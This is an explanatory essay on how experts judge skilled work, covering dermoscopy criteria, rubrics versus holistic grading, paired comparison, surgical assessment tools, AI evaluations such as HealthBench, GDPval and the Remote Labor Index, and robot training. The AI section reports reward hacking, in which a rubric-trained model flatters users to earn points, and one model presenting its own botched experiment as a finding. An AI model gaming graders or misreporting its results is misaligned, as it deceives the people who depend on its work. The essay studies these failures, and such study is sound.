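Dermatologists have tested written criteria for judging purely by sight whether a mole might be melanoma, a potentially deadly skin cancer, and they can check whether the judgment was right. They examine the mole with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface, and have names for dozens of features, such as "pigment network" and "blue-whitish veil".

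Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues (2003), in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, asked 40 experienced dermoscopy users to judge images of 108 lesions over the internet. Surgeons had removed every lesion, so a pathologist's report gave the true diagnosis. The participants used four methods. In pattern analysis, the doctor judges all the features together. The other three, the ABCD rule, the Menzies method and the 7-point checklist, use a fixed set of criteria and a rule for combining them.

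Doctors agreed better on the verdict than on most of the features behind it:

| What the doctors judged | Kappa between doctors |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis by pattern analysis | 0.55 |
| Blood vessels | 0.50 |
| Pigment network | 0.44 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.32 |
| Streaks | 0.30 |
| Blotches | 0.21 |

Some kappas are low because chance agreement is high, not because doctors often disagree. The lowest in the study, 0.17, was for whether a lesion has more than one color. Nearly all lesions do, so chance agreement is very high, and the doctors must have agreed about 94% of the time. Disagreement about the veil is more serious. Doctors reported a veil in about half of their judgments of melanomas and a quarter of their judgments of harmless moles, and two doctors would agree on roughly 70% of lesions, compared with 56% by chance.

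Using pattern analysis, the doctors identified 83.7% of melanomas and correctly cleared 83.4% of harmless moles. With the other methods, which used fixed criteria, they found about as many melanomas but mistook 28 to 30 of every 100 harmless moles for melanoma, compared with about 17 by pattern analysis. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, because 21 of the 40 doctors already preferred pattern analysis. Taking the doctors' majority verdict improved the results of every method, identifying all the melanomas with pattern analysis and 96.3% with the others.

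Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise with 130 participants of varied experience and 477 lesions in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*. Agreement on most criteria was again poor to fair. It was among the highest for "architectural disorder", a vague term for how chaotic the lesion looks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. This criterion was also the best predictor of melanoma, with odds 6.6 times as high for lesions with marked disorder as for those with none. For "regression", which sounds more precise, the correlation was 0.11. Participants' indecision was also informative, because those who could not decide whether a pattern was symmetrical were disproportionately looking at melanomas.

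Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, also found that doctors agreed better about overall organization than about many fine structures. Their kappas ranged from 0.05 for "structureless brown areas" to 0.55 for "shiny white streaks". In the larger study, shiny white structures had a kappa of only 0.16. The five observers came from two hospitals in Madrid, so they may have learned to use the term in the same way by working together. They also looked only at images taken with polarized light, while the larger study mixed two kinds of lighting, which emphasize different structures.

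The simpler methods were designed to help novices and, unsurprisingly, do little for experts. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a checklist for moles on the palms and soles, in which 175 readers judged 677 lesions. The checklist identified 92.5% of melanomas and cleared 65% of harmless moles, but did no better than readers' unaided recognition. Pham and colleagues still think it is useful for teaching and for standardizing how doctors examine moles.

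### Sadler's case against preset criteria

The education researcher Royce Sadler also noticed that university teachers often agree on a grade while disagreeing about the separate criteria. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that no fixed list of criteria can fully capture a judgment of complex work, such as an essay or a studio design.

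Sadler's first reason is that any list of criteria is a sample. A typical rubric for written work has six to 12, but he had once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have gone on. Some works will be good or bad in ways that aren't on the list. A teacher who sticks to the rubric has to ignore these, even when they are the main reason for the grade the teacher would otherwise give. Following Polanyi, Sadler also thinks some criteria can't be put into words.

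Adding up points also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. A teapot that leaks should not pass because its glaze is beautiful. Criteria also interact. Thick walls may suit a heavy stoneware bowl but ruin a delicate porcelain one, yet a rubric gives the same points for wall thickness in both cases. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, too many for anyone to assign points to each.

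According to Sadler, markers often form a view of the whole piece, then adjust the scores on the criteria until the total gives the grade they think it deserves. The grade still reflects their overall judgment, but the scores don't reliably show how much each criterion mattered, because the marker chose them to fit the grade.

Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is complete. Someone tries to find or make a piece of work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, then one that does well on every criterion but is not good. If both attempts fail, the list is sufficient. A pottery workshop could run this test in an afternoon with its best and worst pots, and a company that writes rubrics for AI output could do the same with its best and worst outputs.

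He doesn't pretend that overall grading is reliable. Markers are harsher on an average essay when it follows several excellent ones, they favor students they like, they may be prejudiced, and their standards drift over a long session. (He adds that the small judgments in a rubric probably suffer from the same faults.)

Rubric researchers have replied that most of this criticism lacks evidence. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 27 publications and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Many critics relied on anecdotes, or assumed that teachers use rubrics only for high-stakes grading. In *Revitalising rubrics*, Campbell and Bokhove make the same complaint about Sadler's criticism. They accept that rubrics are imperfect but argue that rubrics capture enough to be useful,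 especially for showing students what to aim for.

The complaint is partly fair, because Sadler developed his observations in conversation with academics and doesn't measure how often a rubric produces the wrong grade. But the 2011 study by Bloxham and colleagues that Campbell and Bokhove cite as better evidence supports one of those observations. It found that markers tend to judge the whole piece first and turn to the criteria afterwards.

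How much it matters that a checklist leaves something out has to be tested, and the results vary. For the simulated clinical tasks, checklist scores and overall ratings largely agreed. For moles, fixed criteria led to 12 or 13 extra false alarms per hundred harmless lesions. The formulas in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, which, like checklists, can't represent interactions, were on average more accurate than the people whose judgments they modeled. Sadler argues that such results don't carry over to grading because an essay has no true grade to check against. He has a point about essays and perhaps about the look of a teapot, but his argument doesn't apply to whether the teapot leaks, and he explicitly leaves aside work that can be judged by direct measurement.

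### Asking only which is better

In paired comparison, a judge sees two pieces of work and says which is better, without scoring them or using any criteria. The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in 1927 how to turn many such choices into a scale. One advantage is that a strict judge and a lenient one may agree on which of two bowls is better, even if they would give the same bowl different marks.

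Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version most people now use in 1952. Each piece has a position on the scale, a for piece A and b for piece B, and the chance that a judge prefers A depends only on the gap between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

If the gap is 0, the two pieces are equally likely to be preferred. Suppose judges compare bowls A and B 20 times and prefer A 15 times. The estimated chance that A is preferred is 0.75, so the odds are 3 to 1. The gap, a − b, is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is ln 3, or about 1.1.

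Suppose B beats a third bowl, C, by the same margin. The gaps add up to 2.2, which means odds of 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time even if nobody has compared them. Judges therefore don't need to see every possible pair. In practice, a computer finds the positions that best fit all the choices at once. Twenty comparisons alone give only a rough estimate, since a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 0.1 to 2.1.

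Richard Kimbell's group at Goldsmiths tried the method on school design projects, which pupils had recorded in portfolios of sketches, photographs and voice notes. Twenty-eight judges made about 3,000 comparisons among some 350 portfolios, and the resulting scale had a reliability of 0.95. Verhavert and colleagues pooled 49 assessments in 2019 and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

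Those figures give an estimate of the judging time. With 12 comparisons for each of 100 bowls, judges would make 600 choices, because every choice involves two bowls. At 30 seconds per choice, that takes five hours. The same number of choices would take 40 hours for portfolios that need four minutes per choice, and reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 100 hours. Marking 100 portfolios once with a rubric, at ten minutes each, takes under 17 hours. Paired comparison therefore takes little time when judges can take in each piece quickly, but a lot when the work is long.

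The high reliabilities describe the pooled opinion of many judges, and pooling that many rubric scores would also raise reliability. Some systems, including the one used for the design projects, save time by pairing pieces of work that seem closely matched on the judgments so far. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed by simulation in 2015 that this can inflate the reliability figure considerably, so that it looks respectable even when the simulated judges choose at random.

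The usual objection to paired comparison is that it produces a ranking without reasons. A potter who comes 40th out of 100 doesn't learn what to change, and nobody can tell whether the judges were responding to the form of the bowl or to the lighting in the photograph. The scale also has no pass mark, so the top-ranked weld could still be dangerous.

Both problems have partial solutions. To set a pass mark on the scale, judges can compare the new welds with a few whose strength is already known. To find reasons, Campbell and Bokhove suggest a "backwards rubric", in which teachers use paired comparison to identify the best work and then study it to write criteria. A researcher could also measure the bowls and fit weights to their positions on the scale, as in policy capturing. Neither method will reveal a cue that the judges never had, so if feel matters, they have to handle the bowls as they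 compare them.

### Building an assessment from interviews

Surgeons need criteria for assessing trainees, because a trainee who fails is entitled to know why. But an assessment tool can include a judgment without explaining how to make it, as Sullivan and colleagues' colonoscopy list does. In *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues (2015) quote an item from a tool that 55 experts helped to write. The item is whether the doctor recognizes that the flexible tube has formed a loop inside the patient. They recorded 20 doctors thinking aloud during the procedure and afterwards interviewed nine of them using the video. One explained that a loop is forming when the picture on the screen stops moving in step with the tube. Another described feeling the tension vanish with a "clunk" as the tube straightened.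 A rater could check for the first sign on a video, but would have to hold the tube to notice the second.

The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* makes interviews of this kind a fixed part of writing an assessment. Two to four expert surgeons first watch videos of the operation and break it into steps. Interviewers then take a larger group through the steps and ask about good and bad performance, errors they have made or seen, and what matters most for the patient. Two researchers organize the answers into a list that includes every variation in technique.

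The next step is a Delphi survey, in which experts vote separately, see the group's results and comments, and vote again. They rate each item as mandatory, optional or prohibited, and the recommended threshold is 70% agreement. A wider group, nearly 200 surgeons in one earlier project, then scores each step for importance and difficulty, and each error for its effect on patients. A committee uses these scores to decide what goes into the tool, which has a scale from one to four for grading surgeons and a description of each grade.

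The panel's vote should remove the eccentric habits of individual surgeons. It may also remove cues that only a few surgeons have noticed, since panelists are unlikely to vote for an item they don't recognize. A similar vote might have excluded the nurses' unpublished signs of sepsis.

The framework then adds checks that a list of steps lacks. Five to seven people, including surgeons who took no part in the earlier stages, try the tool on photographs or videos and think aloud as they score. Raters train on reference videos with agreed scores, which show them what "good tissue handling" looks like, much as the needle researchers defined a 10 by having doctors feel it. Regular audits check whether raters still agree, and the societies want the data analysed at least every three to five years because surgical technique changes.

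The framework assesses validity using a scheme by the psychologist Samuel Messick. The scheme usually covers whether the content represents the skill, whether raters use the scale as intended, whether the items are consistent with one another, whether scores are related to other measures, and how the test affects people. The link to other measures is the most important here because it can provide independent evidence for a list that surgeons wrote to test surgeons. If surgeons with high scores have fewer complications, the tool is measuring something that matters to patients. The framework cites earlier research that reports links between surgical ratings and patient outcomes.

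Developing a tool for one operation is slow. The stages for which the framework gives a duration, from the literature review to the pilot, add up to 16 to 20 months. The two societies have used similar methods separately for years, but the joint version is new, and its first project is a tool for keyhole repair of groin hernias. The societies also want their tools to support automated scoring, and they put AI specialists on the committee from the start. They acknowledge that turning descriptions of good surgery into measurements a computer can use will take further work.

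## Expert-written rubrics and evaluations for AI

Surgeons who write an assessment usually expect other surgeons to score it. AI developers may have thousands of outputs to score in a day, so they often pay experts to write the criteria and have a language model apply them. Some developers have found that the resulting scores don't match what a professional would accept, and ask experts to judge each piece of work as a whole instead. Almost all of these evaluations cover documents, images and designs on a screen. Researchers who test robots mostly use simpler measures.

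### From criteria to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well a language model answers questions about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations. The physicians wrote criteria for the conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A grader model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. A program then works out the score:

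score = points for the criteria met / total of all the positive points

Suppose somebody asks about a lump in their neck, and a physician has written four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the person to have a doctor examine the lump | 8 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 7 | No |
| Asks how long the lump has been there | 5 | Yes |
| States that the lump is harmless | −9 | Yes |

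The reply scores 8 + 5 − 9 = 4 out of a possible 20 points, or 20%. Without the false reassurance, it would have scored 65%. A few dangerous replies can go unnoticed in an average of thousands of scores, so OpenAI also looked at the worst of several replies to the same question. By that measure, scores fell by about a third.

OpenAI checked its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, by having physicians mark replies against 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important. It reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports the grader's marking on those 34 criteria, but most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation and were not part of the check. The check also doesn't show whether the physicians wrote down everything that mattered.

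Developers can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes, say, eight replies to the same question, and the grader scores them. The training program then adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many thousands of questions, the model learns to do whatever earns points. If asking how long the lump has been there is worth 5 points, the model may learn to ask even when the person has already given the answer.

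This makes a checklist's faults more serious. The checklist in Hodges and colleagues' study may only have misjudged experienced physicians, but a model trained on it would learn to question patients the way a student does.

Models have already learned to earn rubric points without giving better answers, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, Huang and colleagues trained a language model on a large collection of rubrics and found that it began to open its replies by complimenting the user and close them by praising its own answer. They had to add a rubric that penalized this. Reward hacking could be harder to spot than flattery if a model learned to mention every symptom on a physician's list, because its answers might look thorough.

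To find out whether rubric training improves a model, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues reported in 2025 that using rubrics as rewards raised a model's HealthBench score more than using a single overall grade from another model. But HealthBench is also a set of rubrics, so the test resembled the training, as in Campbell and colleagues' cricothyrotomy trial. Physicians could instead compare the model's replies from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

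AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, ranks models both by how many written requirements they meet and by head-to-head comparison. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met the requirements more often than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower head to head, with 1,785 points to 1,800. Head-to-head points usually follow the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, Opus would win about 52% of comparisons, so the two are practically level in preference despite Fable's lead on the requirements. This is only a hint about rubric training, because it compares two different models rather than one model before and after such training.

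### Meeting the criteria and failing the task

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

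One reason is that easy items may supply most of the points. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Such a report could earn points for its structure, charts and clear summary, although its main conclusion is wrong. It has the same problem as Sadler's imagined work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. A simple improvement is to make a few items compulsory, so that points elsewhere can't make up for failing them.

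In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

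Rubrics work better when the answer consists of facts. Mercor's APEX-Agents gives models tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, such as calculating what a company's payments to shareholders would be worth after a change in its legal structure. A language model checks each answer against a list of separate facts. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider this grading method reasonable because the items are fairly objective. They put the top score in February 2026 at 30%. By the autumn, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a top score of 75.5%, though possibly on a revised set of tasks.

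A rubric for the crowded chart would be harder to write, and an expert might not think of the right criterion until they saw the chart. Shankar and colleagues described this problem in 2024, after watching developers write criteria for grading a language model's outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their minds about the criteria. The researchers called this criteria drift.

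Several theories of tacit knowledge would predict that experts add criteria to a rubric after seeing outputs. Ericsson and Simon argued that experts can report only what they have attended to. If so, a bad piece of work may draw an expert's attention for the first time to a standard they have always applied. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026), which follows Dreyfus, goes further and argues that an explanation can only approximate the intuition behind a judgment. On this view, seeing more outputs would improve a rubric but never complete it.

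AI systems also make mistakes that no professional would think to forbid. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance project in which a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and had no surface textures. An architect who wrote a rubric with human freelancers in mind might award points for a realistic picture without requiring that it show the model.

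Experts should therefore write a rubric in rounds. They could draft it, mark about 30 AI outputs, then revise the criteria and mark the same outputs again until the criteria stop changing. They should then finalize the rubric and test it on outputs they haven't seen. If they keep revising it during the test, they may adjust the criteria to fit the results they expected.

Language models can write rubrics too, and a growing literature, including *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), studies how to tell whether those rubrics are good. A model can draft criteria in seconds from published standards, which may be enough for a contract or a tax return. It would probably do worse where experts use cues that nobody has published. For example, a model trained only on the literature of the time would have had no source for the neonatal nurses' unpublished signs of sepsis.

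### Verdicts on finished work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) test AI systems on real freelance projects, including product design, architecture, animation and 3D modeling. They first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They dropped the rubrics and asked people whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

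The index has 240 projects, which took the original freelancers an average of 29 hours each. An evaluator reads the client's brief, looks at the professional's work and the AI's, and decides whether the AI's is at least as good. Three evaluators judge each project separately, and the majority decides. The share of projects that an AI system passes is its automation rate:

| Date | Best result | Automation rate |
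|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from more generous test conditions. The first systems had one hour per project and little suitable software. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

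Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work was acceptable. Almost everything the first systems produced was a failure, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The figure therefore mainly reflects agreement about obvious failures, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. It is weak evidence of whether evaluators can agree on work that is nearly good enough, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as AI work improved.

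Evaluators comparing two AI systems' work, with ties allowed, agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance (a kappa of about 0.36). They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were over whether a difference was large enough to matter.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also relies on experts' judgments of whole pieces of work, but its tasks are shorter and come mostly from office and professional jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the expert's. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the top figure had reached 74%.

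The professionals gave reasons for their choices, so the researchers could learn more than which output they preferred. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not perfectly blind. They removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

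Two professionals agreed 71% of the time. The score gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie, so choosing at random would score about 50%. Experts therefore disagree quite often about finished work in their own field, even with more than an hour for each comparison. Averaging several verdicts helps, but it takes a lot of expert time. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model, which at an hour each comes to nearly 2,000 hours per model, or about a year's work for one person.

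Verdicts on the Remote Labor Index are much quicker, averaging 11.4 minutes each, but that is little time to inspect work that took a professional days. One project called for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new shape of stone, and realistic pictures of it in gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but on closer examination its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. An evaluator in a hurry might have missed that. Nobody cast the ring either, so the evaluation didn't test whether the prongs would hold the stone.

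Neither evaluation covers craft work itself. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labor, and GDPval excludes manual tasks and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge. A high score on either is good evidence about computer work, but it doesn't show that an AI system can judge by feel or sound.

### Models as judges

Expert verdicts are expensive, so both groups tried to replace the judges with a model. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. If chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, the grader's agreement above chance was roughly a quarter lower than the experts'. The grader also agreed less with human experts when grading capable OpenAI models. OpenAI built it from GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favor their own answers.

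The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened the files in real applications and inspected them as a client might. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

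The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it may be useful for comparing them, but it could not accurately estimate how many projects a client would accept. Matching the pass rate on the earlier systems was also a weak test, because a judge can pass the right number of projects and still pass the wrong ones.

The Center for AI Safety thinks that judging the work takes the same skill with professional software that AI systems lack when they make it. To catch the false bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and check the room's shape. A model judging pottery from photographs would be at a greater disadvantage, since it could not pick up the pot. Anyone using an automated judge should therefore compare it with experts again for every new generation of AI systems, on the individual pieces as well as the total.

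### Scoring robots

A robot's success rate is the share of attempts in which it completes a task. This measure is easy to understand, but it gives a robot that nearly closes a drawer the same score as one that never moves. Researchers therefore often add a progress score, which gives partial credit for how far the robot got.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) added paired comparisons of seven policies, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm and two-fingered gripper but chose their own tasks and arranged their own scenes. For each comparison, an evaluator ran two unidentified policies one after the other from nearly the same starting position, then scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, said which was better and explained why.

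They made 612 comparisons. The standard Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but here the conditions varied. If a task is so easy that every policy succeeds, a preference is weak evidence of ability. The researchers therefore used a formula that also estimates how difficult the tasks were and which policies suited which kinds of task.

To check the ranking, the researchers had evaluators run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison, which made 4,284 attempts in all. They then built a reference ranking from average progress scores. The paired comparisons matched this reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The result is good evidence for testing robots on many varied tasks. But because the reference ranking was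 based on progress scores, the result can't show that preferences capture some quality those scores leave out.

Better evidence for that comes from the evaluators' explanations. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. This is a small part of what a craftsperson would call workmanship. For a robot that files the edge of a silver strip, all three measures would leave out something important:

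| Measure | What it would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | How often the robot finishes with a straight edge | Scratches, wasted silver, and how close a failed attempt came |
| Progress score | How much of the edge the robot has filed | Whether the filed part is any good |
| Paired comparison | Which of two robots did better | Whether either is good enough to sell, and any fault the evaluator can't see or feel |

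The choice of evaluator also matters more for filing silver than for shutting a drawer. Anyone can tell whether a drawer is shut, so robotics researchers can judge such tasks well. A researcher comparing two filed edges might prefer the robot that moved more smoothly, while a silversmith would run a thumb along the metal. Sensors in the file could also record force, but someone would still have to find out which patterns of force go with good edges.

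### A rubric for stone setting

The components of a better evaluation for craft work already exist, and stone setting shows how they could be combined. A setter bends metal prongs over the edge of a stone to hold it in a ring. Setters check the result by looking at it closely, drawing a cloth across the prongs to see if it snags, and tapping the ring to listen for a rattle. Suppose a company is training a robot to set stones and wants a rubric to grade the rings.

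It could start with critical decision interviews, in which eight setters would each describe a ring that had fooled them, such as one that passed inspection and lost its stone a month later. The interviews would supply possible criteria and a list of hard cases to test. The hard cases would be just as useful as the criteria, because an ordinary batch would consist mainly of obviously good and obviously bad work, which almost any rubric can sort.

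The company would then have apprentices, experienced setters and the robot make 400 rings in cheap metal with synthetic stones. Half would be routine, and half would have the kinds of faults described in the interviews. Five setters from different workshops, none of whom took part in the interviews, would handle each ring without knowing who had made it and say only whether they would let it leave the shop. They would see 50 of the rings twice to measure their consistency. At two minutes per verdict, this would take each setter 15 hours. If a single setter's verdicts had a reliability of 0.4, averaging the verdicts of five would raise it to about 0.77.

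Next, two assistants who didn't know the verdicts would score every ring on each criterion from the interviews, such as the gap between prong and stone or whether the cloth snagged. Where they disagreed a lot, the company would rewrite the criterion or add reference photographs. A statistician would use 200 of the rings to work out how many points each criterion should carry to best predict the majority verdict, because the weights experts say they use often differ from the ones they actually use. A ring with a loose stone would fail regardless of its other points.

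The other 200 rings would test the rubric. Each maker's rings should all be in the same half, so that the rubric can't succeed by picking up a maker's habits. The company could also use these rings to test whether the interviews were worth the time. None of the evaluations above compared a rubric based on cognitive task analysis with one that experts wrote in the ordinary way. A second group of setters would spend the same number of hours writing a rubric without interviews, and a language model would write a third. The statistician would fit the points for all three in the same way.

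Suppose the interview rubric matched the setters' majority verdict on 170 of the 200 test rings and the ordinary rubric matched it on 150. If the interview rubric alone was right on 30 rings and the ordinary rubric alone was right on 10, luck would produce a difference this large about 0.2% of the time. With the same percentages on only 80 test rings, luck would produce the difference about 8% of the time, so the result would be much less convincing.

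The company should also compare each setter with the majority of the other four. If setters matched their colleagues on 92% of rings and the interview rubric was right on 85%, the 7-point gap would be a rough measure of what the rubric still lacked. The assistants might have marked a criterion badly, or the setters might be using a cue that nobody had mentioned. The company could show the setters the rings that the rubric got wrong and ask about them, but it would then need new rings to test the revised rubric.

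Setters can be wrong too, so the company would finally shake every ring in a machine that imitates months of wear. If a stone came loose from a ring that all the setters had passed, they would learn of a fault that none of them had known to look for.

The company should use the rubric to train the robot only after this. Setters would then compare 100 pairs of rings, each with one ring made before the training and one made after, without knowing which was which. If the average rubric score had risen from 60 to 85 but the setters preferred the newer ring in only 50 of the pairs, the robot would have learned to earn points without setting stones any better.

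A cheaper version could use photographs and ask an AI system to rank the possible faults, then score its ranking against a panel's, as ShadowBox does with trainees. But a photograph can't show whether a ring rattles. To find out how much this matters, the setters could judge some of the rings from photographs and then, a few weeks later, in the hand. If handling a ring regularly changed their verdict, the photograph lacked information they needed, and testing an AI system on that ring with the photograph alone would be unfair.

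## Demonstrations of skilled physical work as training data

A rubric can grade how well a robot sets a gemstone, but the robot first has to learn how to bend a prong. Many robots now learn such movements from demonstrations, which can capture knowledge that an interview would miss. A robot that only copies good work doesn't learn what to do when its own work goes wrong, so researchers also record people correcting robots.

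### Learning by imitation

A demonstration is a series of pairs, each containing an observation and the action the person took next. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrated tasks by remotely controlling a two-armed robot. Each observation included images from three cameras and the positions of the arms and grippers. The arms take 50 commands a second, so a ten-minute task produces about 30,000 pairs.

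Imitation training adjusts the robot's policy (its control program) until the person's actions become as probable as possible:

maximize Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the action the person took, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The sum runs over every observation-action pair in the recordings. The formula doesn't represent why the person acted or whether the action worked.

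Small errors compound over a long task. If a policy gets each step right 99% of the time and any wrong step ruins the task, it will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 200-step task 13% of the time. Real robots can do worse, because a small slip may leave the gripper somewhere no demonstrator put it. The policy then has no example to copy, and its next step is more likely to be wrong.

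A robot that can repair half of its slips will finish the 100-step task 61% of the time, and one that can repair nine in ten will finish it 90% of the time. But recordings of experts contain few repairs, because experts seldom slip.

Gaps in recorded data may not show up until a robot tries the task. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes an AI coding agent that wrote policies for a motorized endoscope, a flexible camera that moves through the body. Recorded data supported one way of inserting it, but physical trials revealed hazardous behavior that did not appear in the data. The agent used the failed attempts to revise the policy, and successful insertions rose from 2 of 21 in the first version to 17 of 21 in the fourth.

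Recording more experts doesn't necessarily improve a policy. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites research showing that a greater variety of situations does not always improve a policy, while inconsistent actions often make it worse. If one potter opens the clay quickly with wet hands and another slowly with drier ones, a policy that blends the two methods may fail at both. Interviewers can record both methods and ask each potter the reasons for theirs, but a policy can tell the methods apart only if something in the data distinguishes them.

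### A surgeon's knot

For *Analysis of the Structure of Surgical Activity*, Vedula, Malpani and colleagues (2016) recorded 18 surgeons making one stitch and tying a knot with a surgical robot, which copies the surgeon's hand movements. Four were experts in robotic surgery and 14 were trainees. The recordings cover 135 attempts and include video and the position of the instruments.

They then divided each attempt into gestures, such as driving the needle through or looping the thread around an instrument. To name the gestures, they had an expert surgeon narrate videos of the task and then refined the list with her. They added four of the final 30 gestures only when they began labeling the videos, so the surgeon had named most of the task's parts, but not all, while watching it.

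Experts averaged 26.3 gestures per attempt, of which 1.0 were faulty, while trainees averaged 31.3, of which 2.8 were faulty. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated repeated attempts by the same surgeon as independent and there were only four experts. If experts' faults fell at random, about 37% of their attempts would have had none. A robot with a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right would finish without error equally often, but a surgeon can usually correct a fault and continue.

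Experts also made fewer of the small adjustments that reposition an instrument or thread. This is a mark of skill, but a robot trained only on their demonstrations would have fewer examples of how to get back into position.

These recordings capture details that an interview about knot-tying would mostly miss, such as the needle's path and the length and order of the gestures. They don't show what the surgeon was attending to. A half-second pause before tightening could mean that she was checking the thread, waiting for the picture to clear, or deciding against a different angle. Eye-tracking would show where she looked during the pause, but not what she was looking for. An expert's movements also don't show the options she ruled out, although these may be the most useful thing to teach.

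### Force and touch

The lack of touch data is a smaller problem in this study than it would be in most crafts, because the surgical robot gives the surgeon little or no feeling of force through the controls. An expert therefore judges the tension of the thread largely by eye, and the video records much of the information she uses. A surgeon who ties the knot by hand also relies on feeling the thread tighten, which a video would not record.

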